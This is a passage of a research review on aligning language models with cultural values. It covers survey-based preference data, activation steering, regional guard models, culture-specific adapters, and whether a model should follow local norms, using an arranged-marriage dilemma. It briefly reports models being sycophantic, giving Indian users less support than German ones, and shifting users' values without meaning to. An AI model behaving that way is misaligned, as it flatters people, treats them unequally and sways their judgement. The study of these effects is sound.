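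### Raters can only choose between the answers they see

Developers could ask people in several countries to choose the preferred answers instead. This helps only if the answers differ in their values, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday prompts, and preferred values varied widely within each country. The 21 models tested gave English answers that were almost all secular and self-expressive, which matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

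When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values. A rater who would like an answer offering religious comfort after a death often has none to choose, so the rater's choice cannot train the model to offer it.

To test a remedy, the researchers took prompts from PRISM, a collection of 27,172 choices by 1,500 people, and compared three sets of answers:

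- several answers that one Llama model wrote independently
- PRISM's original answers, from 21 models
- four answers that one Llama model wrote together, after an instruction to represent diverse values

For each set, GPT-4o picked the answers that best fitted a particular value, such as traditional or secular. The researchers fine-tuned two Llama models on these choices, and GPT-4o then compared the tuned models' answers with the originals'. With the first two sets, the tuned models won only about half the time, so the training had hardly changed their values. With the third set, they won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Asking one model for variety therefore worked better than collecting answers from 21 models. This fits the earlier finding by Bhatia and colleagues that training on choices changes little when both answers express the same values.

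GPT-4o both picked the training answers and graded the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn these values but does not show that the tuned models would suit people in Brazil or India. Zhang, Milli and colleagues then used the third method to collect 233,319 choices from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the choices in this dataset, Community Alignment, are in languages other than English.

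People also choose answers for reasons unrelated to values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* examined the reasons people in PRISM gave for their choices in conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4 per cent of the comments mentioned agreement with the answer's values, compared with 55.7 per cent for helpfulness and 29.5 per cent for factual accuracy. Even among the pairs of answers whose values differed most, the share was 10.4 per cent. Some people may have chosen based on values without saying so. But a model trained on such choices could easily learn to write more helpful answers while keeping its default norms.

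### Shifting a value while the model runs

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it, by adding to its hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent a text at each layer. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) used it in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* to move models along the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map.

They first had Gemini 2.5 Flash write dilemmas based on the ten map questions, and kept 600 set in families, workplaces and legal settings. In one, a company plans to replace religious holidays with days off that employees choose for themselves, and the model has to support or oppose the plan. To find the direction from traditional to secular values, the researchers took these steps:

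1. Give the model a dilemma followed by the secular choice, and record the hidden state at a particular layer.
2. Give it the same dilemma followed by the traditional choice, and record the hidden state again.
3. Subtract the second list of numbers from the first, which removes much of what the two texts have in common.
4. Average the differences over many dilemmas to get a single direction, v.

When the model later faced new dilemmas, they added a multiple of this direction to its hidden states in four layers:

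h′ = h + α × v

Here h is the original hidden state, h′ is the altered one and α is the strength of the change. A negative α moves the model towards traditional values. To measure the effect, they used the model's raw scores for the two options, z_secular and z_traditional:

P(secular) = e^z_secular / (e^z_secular + e^z_traditional)

If the scores are equal, the probability of the secular choice is 50 per cent. If steering raises the secular score by 1, it rises to 73 per cent. Increasing the steering strength, α, beyond about 0.5 to 0.6 had no further effect.

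Dang and colleagues tried to match Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, all far smaller than the leading models of December 2026, to Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. Steering combined with a prompt describing the country's survey answers brought the models significantly closer to the target in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and country. Prompts alone had not moved Llama significantly closer. Some improvement was likely anyway, because the researchers chose α to minimise the distance from each country's position.

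The main problem is that moving a model along one axis also moves it along the other. The researchers measured this as:

E = |movement along the other axis| / |movement along the intended axis|

With steering alone, E was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. This means Qwen moved 0.81 units along the other axis for every unit it moved along the intended one. Adding a prompt reduced the ratio to 0.53 for Llama but changed it little for the other two. The axes also correlate across countries in human data, at 0.474, so some of this movement may reflect how values go together in people. But the movement makes it hard to match countries with unusual combinations of values. Americans are more traditional than people in most rich countries but still value self-expression, and steering a model towards traditional values would tend to make it less self-expressive.

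The method also makes it hard to adjust norms about authority separately. Respect for authority is one of five items on the traditional-secular axis, along with religion, children's obedience, abortion and national pride. A developer who steered the model along this axis to make workplace advice more deferential could also change its answers about abortion. In workplace dilemmas, E ranged from 0.73 to 0.88 with steering alone.

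Steering also lowered the models' accuracy on a general test of 1,000 questions. Gemma's score fell from 60.8 to 56.4 per cent with steering alone, and to 53.0 per cent with one of the combined methods. Qwen and Llama lost about two to three percentage points with steering alone. The detailed country prompt without steering also lowered Gemma's score, to 56.2 per cent.

The models only chose between two options, so the experiment does not show whether steering would change the advice they give in their own words. Even in people, survey answers are an imperfect guide to choices in dilemmas. When the researchers gave 65 Vietnamese people both the survey questions and matching dilemmas, the two sets of answers were significantly related for only six of the ten values, though there might have been more with a larger sample.

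### Models and guard models built for a region

Another option is to build models for the people who will use them. For *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) created safety data in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. They drew up ten categories of harm with advice from two experts on AI governance in Africa. Grok 3 then wrote country-specific scenarios about problems such as ethnic tension and access to healthcare. For each scenario, it wrote two harmless and two harmful prompts, so a model cannot identify the harmful ones by their subject. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labelled the prompts and corrected machine translations into the local languages.

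Many existing guard models did badly. ShieldGemma 9B, for example, scored 53.1 per cent in the African languages on F1, a measure that reflects both missed harm and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent, because about half of the prompts were harmful. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while other guard models more often flagged harmless ones.

Azime and colleagues trained their own guard model, with only 270 million parameters, on an expanded version of the data. They report that it is competitive with guard models up to 30 times larger. It needs little compute to run, but matching ShieldGemma is weak evidence that it works well. Grok 3 wrote both the training and test prompts, so the model may do less well on prompts written by people.

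The researchers also tested whether general-purpose models adapted to African languages give better answers than global ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the answers from 0 to 100. The table shows results in the African languages for some of the models, including two sizes of AfriqueQwen3.5, an African-adapted model.

| Model | Safety | Cultural understanding | Language quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 93.4 | 86.2 |
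| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 72.0 | 46.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 50.6 | 59.0 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 27.1 | 16.4 |

Adaptation seems to help a lot when the models are the same size. AfriqueQwen3.5 4B scored more than twice as high as Qwen3.5 4B on cultural understanding and language. But GPT-5.6 Luna, a larger global model, did better still, even on cultural understanding. The judge comes from the same model family and may have favoured it, but this could hardly explain its 26-point lead over the best African-adapted model in the table.

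Recognising a harmful prompt did not ensure a safe answer. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B was the best open-weight model at labelling prompts as safe or unsafe, with an F1 of 90.6 per cent, but it scored only 55.1 for the safety of its own answers. As in other tests in lower-resource languages, models often failed to help with a harmful request only because their answers were garbled or incomplete. Better training in these languages could therefore make the models more dangerous unless it also taught them to refuse.

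Fine-tuning on the AfriGuard data had mixed effects. Training on prompts and suitable answers raised Tiny Aya Earth's F1 for labelling prompts in African languages from 75.5 to 86.8 per cent and improved its answers. Adding harm types to the training examples helped AfriqueQwen3.5 4B identify them but made its answers worse, even in English.

AfriGuard tests safety, so it does not show whether regional models fit local views on authority or disputes. Other evidence suggests that a model's origin somewhat influences its values but does not make them closely match those of its home culture. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) describes a test based on GLOBE in which Chinese and American models partly reflected the values of their home cultures. Luther and Brown, however, found that none of the eight models they tested on Hofstede's questionnaire came close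 to China's scores, although two were Chinese. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, regional and culturally fine-tuned models also reproduced the values of people in four Asian countries less accurately than small random samples of those people did.

Regional models may have an advantage in cultural knowledge, particularly in the local language. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested models on culture-specific questions in the original language and in English translation. Models in general did slightly better when the Arabic questions were translated into English, but models from the United Arab Emirates did much better in Arabic. Chinese models also gained more than others from being asked in Chinese.

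### Combining culturally tuned models

Training one model for many countries is cheaper than maintaining a full model for each, but what the model learns about one culture can interfere with what it learns about another. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, tried to prevent this with adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers can train while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

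CultureManager has one adapter per culture. GPT-4o searches the web for material about a culture and turns it into about 1,000 training examples in the format of the intended task. When a new text arrives, the model predicts which culture it belongs to and switches on the matching adapter, or none.

In each of five languages, the researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on two tasks, such as detecting hate speech, threats or stereotypes. The table compares CultureManager's average F1 scores, where 100 is perfect, with those for a cultural prompt and for fine-tuning on World Values Survey answers.

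| Method | Arabic | Bengali | Chinese | Spanish | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.0 | 48.2 | 30.0 | 48.4 | 44.1 |
| Cultural prompt | 56.3 | 49.3 | 27.6 | 52.6 | 57.4 |
| Survey answers, one culture | 43.0 | 49.2 | 23.0 | 49.8 | 52.6 |
| Survey answers, all five cultures | 37.6 | 48.3 | 23.6 | 45.4 | 44.5 |
| CultureManager | 57.2 | 51.5 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 61.7 |

Fine-tuning on survey answers improved content moderation in four languages and harmed it in Chinese. It did worse than a prompt in all five. Training on all five cultures together lowered the scores in every language except Chinese. But with an enlarged version of the survey data, training on all the cultures together worked better in three of the five languages than training on one culture.

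CultureManager beat the cultural prompt by 1 to 4 points in four languages and by 22 in Chinese. One of the two Chinese tasks was spam detection, where it scored 63.5, compared with 43.3 for the original model. Detecting spam depends less on cultural norms than detecting hate speech does, so some of the gain probably came from practice with the task. Scores on the other Chinese task, detecting gender bias, varied greatly between training runs.

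Choosing an adapter from the text alone also has limits, because a message in Spanish could come from Spain or from many countries in Latin America. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CuMA*, therefore base the choice on the user as well. Their system takes a short profile, such as a 55-year-old Buddhist living in Thailand, and combines it with the text to select two of eight adapters. It then adds their contributions to the model's ordinary output:

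h′ = W₀h + g₁A₁(h) + g₂A₂(h)

W₀h is what the unchanged model would compute from its current state h. The two selected adapters add the changes A₁(h) and A₂(h), weighted by g₁ and g₂. People with different profiles can therefore get different answers to the same question, while similar groups share adapters.

Sun and colleagues tested how often Qwen3 8B correctly predicted a person's answer to a World Values Survey question from that person's profile. The original model was right 31.7 per cent of the time, a model with one ordinary adapter 40.1 per cent and CuMA 50.6 per cent. For types of profile missing from the training data, the ordinary adapter's accuracy fell to 32.4 per cent, losing nearly all of its gain, while CuMA's fell to 48.1 per cent.

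One paper argues that a model with a single set of weights settles on a bland average when it learns from groups that disagree. Its proof covers only models whose predictions have a single peak, whereas a language model can give equal probability to two opposite answers. Its results still suggest that separate adapters help in practice.

CuMA also improved written answers when the researchers trained it on Community Alignment. GPT-4o preferred CuMA's answers to the original model's 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 68.5 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model. But CuMA needs personal information that users may not want to give. It also predicted only about half of people's survey answers correctly, so a developer who relied on it would often misjudge users' views.

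Developers can also combine views before training, by letting members of the public propose and vote on the principles a model should follow. The result then depends on how the developers count the votes. Suppose 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another want the model to encourage employees to object openly to a manager, and the first group is twice as large. The principle passes a joint vote with 57 per cent, but if it needs a majority in each group, it fails and the model keeps whatever default it already had. CultureManager and CuMA avoid the choice between these voting rules by giving different users different answers.

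### Does a better fit with surveys change advice?

Several of these methods aim to match survey answers, but matching them is useful only if it affects what a model does elsewhere. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning open-weight models to rate a chosen value higher or lower while leaving other values alone. The training changed answers to new survey questions and sometimes changed behaviour in other tests, but the effect depended strongly on the model and the value. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tested models on survey questions left out of their training and found that survey training can reduce the differences between countries that it is supposed to teach.

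Survey answers predict decisions poorly, even for the people who give them. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore completed a values questionnaire and then ranked the values that mattered in particular situations. Their questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values they would rank higher about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A language model sorted the values into the questionnaire's categories, and its errors may have lowered that figure.

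Priorities also changed with the topic. People gave conformity more weight than independence in questions about law and rights, but much less in questions about their own life choices. A model that matched a country's overall conformity score could therefore still give unsuitable advice about both a workplace rule and a marriage.

A retrained model also has to be tested on the advice it writes. In the CultureLens test by Arif and colleagues, the models' default advice fitted English-speaking countries better than others by more than 20 percentage points. When the models chose between two options instead of writing freely, the gap was at most 11 points, and for Gemma it disappeared. A developer who used only multiple-choice questions could therefore conclude that the default was gone when it remained in the model's written advice. Testing written answers is not enough either, because fine-tuning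 in CC-MEDIATION greatly improved the mediators' messages but did not clearly improve how the simulated speakers responded.

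## Should a model follow local norms?

Surveys can show how much a model's advice differs from what people in a country think, but not whether the model should match their views more closely. Researchers have proposed four policies: match the user's culture, apply the same norms everywhere, present several defensible answers, or follow the individual user's stated wishes.

A dilemma from *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* shows where these policies diverge. A user's family has found an educated, financially stable person from a respected family and strongly wants the user to marry them. The user feels no emotional connection. The family says that feelings grow after commitment and has already begun making plans. Suppose the user is a daughter in India who asks whether to refuse.

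### Match the user's culture

One view of cultural alignment is that a model should "mirror the collective beliefs, values, and norms of specific user groups", a definition that *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) quotes and criticises. A model that did this would treat the parents' judgement as a serious reason to accept. It might suggest that the daughter meet the man a few more times and ask a trusted aunt to tell her parents about any remaining doubts.

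The daughter has to live among people who hold these norms, which is a good reason to take the norms seriously. She could lose her relatives' support if she flatly refuses, and an adviser who overlooks that risk gives bad advice, even if the same advice would suit someone in Stockholm. Developers abroad also have no obvious authority to decide how Indian families should arrange marriages.

*'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* argues that collecting ever more cultural data as a checklist reduces cultures to static stereotypes. Country labels in prompts can have the same effect, as when GPT-5 exaggerated Chinese deference. The argument for matching local norms also has a gap, because the daughter's need to know that a refusal would hurt her parents doesn't mean she ought to accept. A model can tell her how they would probably react without endorsing their reaction.

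### Keep one set of norms everywhere

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 requires the "free and full consent of the intending spouses" for any marriage. A model that applied this rule everywhere would tell daughters in India and Sweden alike that their parents may propose a husband but they are free to refuse. If that freedom depended on local agreement, it would protect women least in places where few people recognise it, which is where they most need protection.

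Developers have relied on broad universal principles. According to Rahman and Salam, early alignment work prioritized helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness while sidestepping cultural differences. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) notes that such work has often taken a Western perspective. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) presents pluralism as an alternative to a "Silicon Valley default".

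This criticism applies much more to a full set of shared norms than to a short list of rights. The rule of consent means that no one may force the daughter to marry, but it leaves open whether she should accept, how long she should take to decide and how she should tell her parents. Developers who gave everyone the same answers to those questions would be imposing their own customs as well as the right to refuse.

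### Present several defensible answers

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) proposes that a model could give the whole range of reasonable answers to a question that has no single correct one. It calls this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", the range of views that people treat as acceptable in public debate. The daughter would read that some people in her position accept and hope for affection to grow, some ask for more time, and others refuse, with the reasons for each and its likely drawbacks. If a model gives only one of these answers, the choice may be arbitrary or due to a bias in its training.

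Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and the roadmap acknowledges that this is difficult. For example, many people believe that a daughter owes her parents obedience, but including that view in the list could add to the pressure on her. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a varied set of answers may still omit positions people hold. For instance, when Zhang, Milli and colleagues had a model write sets of answers, most of the sets included none that expressed traditional values.

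Both papers also describe distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. This makes sense for simulating a survey but is a strange way to give advice. If 60 per cent of people in the daughter's community favoured accepting, the model would advise six in ten daughters in identical circumstances to accept and the rest to refuse.

### Follow the individual's stated wishes

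A model could instead start from what the daughter wants. It would help her find the words and prepare for the reaction if she had decided to refuse, or help her accept, without lecturing her on independence, if she wanted to. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues for fitting norms to the person and situation as well as the culture. Its example is violent content, which a director may need for a horror film and a parent may want to keep from a child.

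Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, also object to building predefined values from surveys into models. They want developers to find out which values matter to people for a particular system, and to let users shape how the system applies those values. This avoids guessing the daughter's opinions from her nationality, and it works equally well for a user who disagrees with most people from her country.

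The main danger is sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* concedes that the mechanisms that make a model culturally sensitive can also make it sycophantic. A stated wish may also reflect pressure from others. If the daughter writes that she wants to accept because her father would otherwise be ashamed of her, a good adviser would ask about that before helping with the wedding. In the original dilemma, she asks what to do without having stated a decision, so the model has to rely on some default, even if only to choose what to ask her first.

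### When a local norm and a personal preference conflict

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested how models choose between a local norm and a personal preference. The norms came from two existing collections, one covering 75 countries and the other 149. GPT-4o then wrote a plausible preference that conflicted with each norm. In one item, guests at an Indian meal are expected to wait for the host, but one guest would rather start while the food is hot.

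Each item involves one person who acts and one who receives the action, such as a guest and a host. The researchers varied both people's ages and genders and the guest's country, producing 318,720 items. They also varied whether the guest, the host or both wanted to depart from the norm. The model had to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference. The main tests used GPT-5.4 mini and small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3, OLMo 2, Mistral and DeepSeek, none of which is among the leading models of December 2026.

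Mistral allowed the preference less than 1 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 mini roughly a third of the time. Llama was the most permissive, but its exact rate is uncertain because the paper reports about 34 per cent in one analysis and 74 to 78 per cent in another.

On average, the models allowed personal preferences more often in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings. They sided with the norm more often in East, Southeast and South Asia, the Middle East, North Africa and some Pacific islands. Llama allowed preferences most often for Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least often for Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia.

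Part of this pattern may come from the norms themselves, since an American item about how much to tip and an Afghan item about covering one's hair differ in more than location. The guest's nationality is a better comparison, because the researchers paired each situation with guests from the same country, a nearby one and a distant one. The models allowed the preference least often when both people came from the same country, at 12.2 per cent of the time, compared with up to 16.7 per cent for foreign guests. Hosts often excuse visitors, so this difference isn't necessarily unfair. But it means the models gave people the least freedom in their own country, which is the daughter's situation.

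How much was at stake also made little difference to the models' answers. They allowed preferences about matters such as health, safety and privacy 23.5 per cent of the time, and preferences about minor convenience 24.4 per cent of the time. In another test, larger open-weight models allowed the preference only 1.9 per cent of the time when the person acting wanted to depart from the norm and the other person wanted to keep it. The daughter and her parents disagree in the same way.

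These results do not show that the models would tell her to marry. Many of the items concern etiquette, where giving way does little harm, and a forced choice does not allow compromise. When models gave open-ended advice about the arranged marriage in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, they strongly favoured the user's own choice.

However, the same audit found a sign of unequal treatment in free-form advice. Across ten otherwise identical dilemmas written in English, the advice had an average individualism score of 4.40 out of 5 when users said they were from Germany and 3.05 when they said they were from India. The models that scored the advice were given the user's country, which may have affected the scores, but the gap is large. A daughter who mentions that she is Indian may therefore get less support for refusing than a German daughter in the same situation.

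Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in five countries about 63 of the situations. Participants said what they would do themselves and what most people would consider appropriate. The table shows how often they chose the personal preference.

| Participants' country | Would do it themselves | Others would consider it appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% |
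| India | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% |

Indian participants were as willing as British and American participants to put their own preference first. They judged situations at home and abroad, and an online sample of this size does not represent a country. Even so, the figures do not justify a model assuming that Indians want less personal choice.

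### When does a cultural trend become a harmful bias?

Rahman and Salam's abstract reports "clear biases", but they call models' preference for Nordic answers a "cultural trend", a term they took from earlier work by AlKhamissi and colleagues. Separating a trend from a harmful bias is useful, but it requires a way to tell when a preference causes harm.

Every adviser has some leaning. A model shows one if it first asks the daughter how she feels, when her aunt would first ask about the man's family, but the daughter can still steer the conversation. The leaning becomes harmful if the model urges her to refuse openly without considering that she might be in danger at home, gives her less help than it would give a German with the same request, or keeps returning to the same view after she has explained hers.

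By this standard, a model could match Indian survey answers perfectly and still be biased against her, because it would give her less help in refusing than it gives women elsewhere. A model far from the Indian average could also do her no harm, so distance from a country's average on a map of values is a poor measure of harm. To measure harm, researchers would have to compare what happens to people who follow the advice, and none of the studies of model defaults has done this.

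### Do a model's defaults change how people write?

A model's cultural leaning matters more if users absorb it. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The study randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as they typed.

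GPT-4o supplied 53 per cent of the text in the Indians' essays and 42 per cent in the Americans'. With its suggestions, the average similarity between the two groups' texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means the same. A statistical classifier also became less accurate at identifying a writer's country. Its accuracy fell from 90.6 to 83.5 per cent overall, and from 82.9 to 60.0 per cent for the emails to the boss. Guessing "Indian" every time would have been right for 55 per cent of the emails written with suggestions.

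Some details disappeared too. Indians who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while those with suggestions wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. GPT-4o's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions chose sushi, compared with none of the 24 who wrote unaided, but with numbers this small the difference could be chance.

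Two groups that copy from the same source will become more alike whatever the source's culture, so Agarwal and colleagues tested the direction of the change by comparing each group's assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones. The suggestions moved Indians towards Americans' unassisted style (standardised effect 0.22) more than they moved Americans towards Indians' (0.12). Both effects are small, and the Indians also accepted more of the suggestions, which could explain some of the difference.

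In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Sakai, Shoda and colleagues asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three emails to a supervisor in their own language: one asking a favour, one disagreeing and one refusing a task. Each participant wrote one email alone and two with complete AI drafts, one direct and the other indirect and apologetic. The drafts came from GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

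Without AI, the Japanese participants wrote more indirectly and apologised more than the Americans. Both groups moved towards the style of whichever draft they received. The Japanese changed most with direct drafts and the Americans with indirect ones, so the influence is not limited to Western styles. Some of this difference is expected, since someone who keeps most of an unfamiliar draft will end up further from their usual style. The experiment shows that people keep much of a draft's style, but the researchers picked the drafts for maximum contrast, so they may not reflect how assistants write by default. If the daughter asked an assistant for a message to her parents and it drafted a blunt refusal, she might well send something blunter than she would have written herself.

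### Do they change what people value?

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether discussing a dilemma with a language model changed people's priorities. They had 200 American adults write advice on three dilemmas and complete a values questionnaire after each. In one, an 18-year-old wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

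The models had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. Even so, participants who talked with them shifted towards putting personal priorities over social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the readers did, on a questionnaire with a six-point scale. This was mainly because they gave more weight to their own success and status, and their concern for others hardly fell. The difference had disappeared by the next dilemma, which they handled without AI.

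This is a problem for the policy of presenting several answers, because a model that recommends nothing may still affect what the daughter considers important while she decides. Part of the effect may come from the extra time participants spent, since the conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the summary. The researchers did not score which side the participants' advice took, so it is unclear whether the change affected what they recommended. All the participants lived in the United States, and none of the three experiments followed people outside the West through a real decision such as a marriage.

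### Disagreement within a country

Matching a user's culture assumes that the culture has a settled view. Borah and colleagues found that people agreed least about situations set in their own country. Norms may look firmer from abroad, and a model that learned about Indian marriage largely from foreign descriptions could miss how much Indians argue about it.

The models were also poor at recognising which situations divide people. The researchers varied the age, gender and country that each model had to assume, and checked whether its answers varied most where people disagreed most. The highest correlation was only 0.24, for GPT-5.4 mini. A model may therefore tell the daughter that everyone around her accepts a custom when people actually disagree about it.

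Minorities have the most to lose when a model follows national norms. If the daughter belongs to a small religious community, the national average mostly describes other people's families. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves out religion, class and caste, which can matter more to an Indian marriage than age does. Matching her community's norms more closely would not fully solve the problem either, because she may disagree with them.

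### A people's norms and a government's demands

Laws are a poor guide to what people think is right. India banned dowries in 1961, yet many families still expect them. If the daughter lived in a country where a woman needs a male guardian's permission to marry, a model should tell her about the law, because ignoring it could put her at risk. The model can do this without saying the law is right or refusing to discuss it.

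Models do not always distinguish a country's laws from its people's norms, as when they cited the law in refusing to criticise a monarch. State-controlled media can also make an official position look like public opinion in models' training text. A developer who wants a model to follow a people's norms therefore needs evidence from the people themselves. In a country where criticism is dangerous, even survey answers may reflect what respondents think is safe to say.
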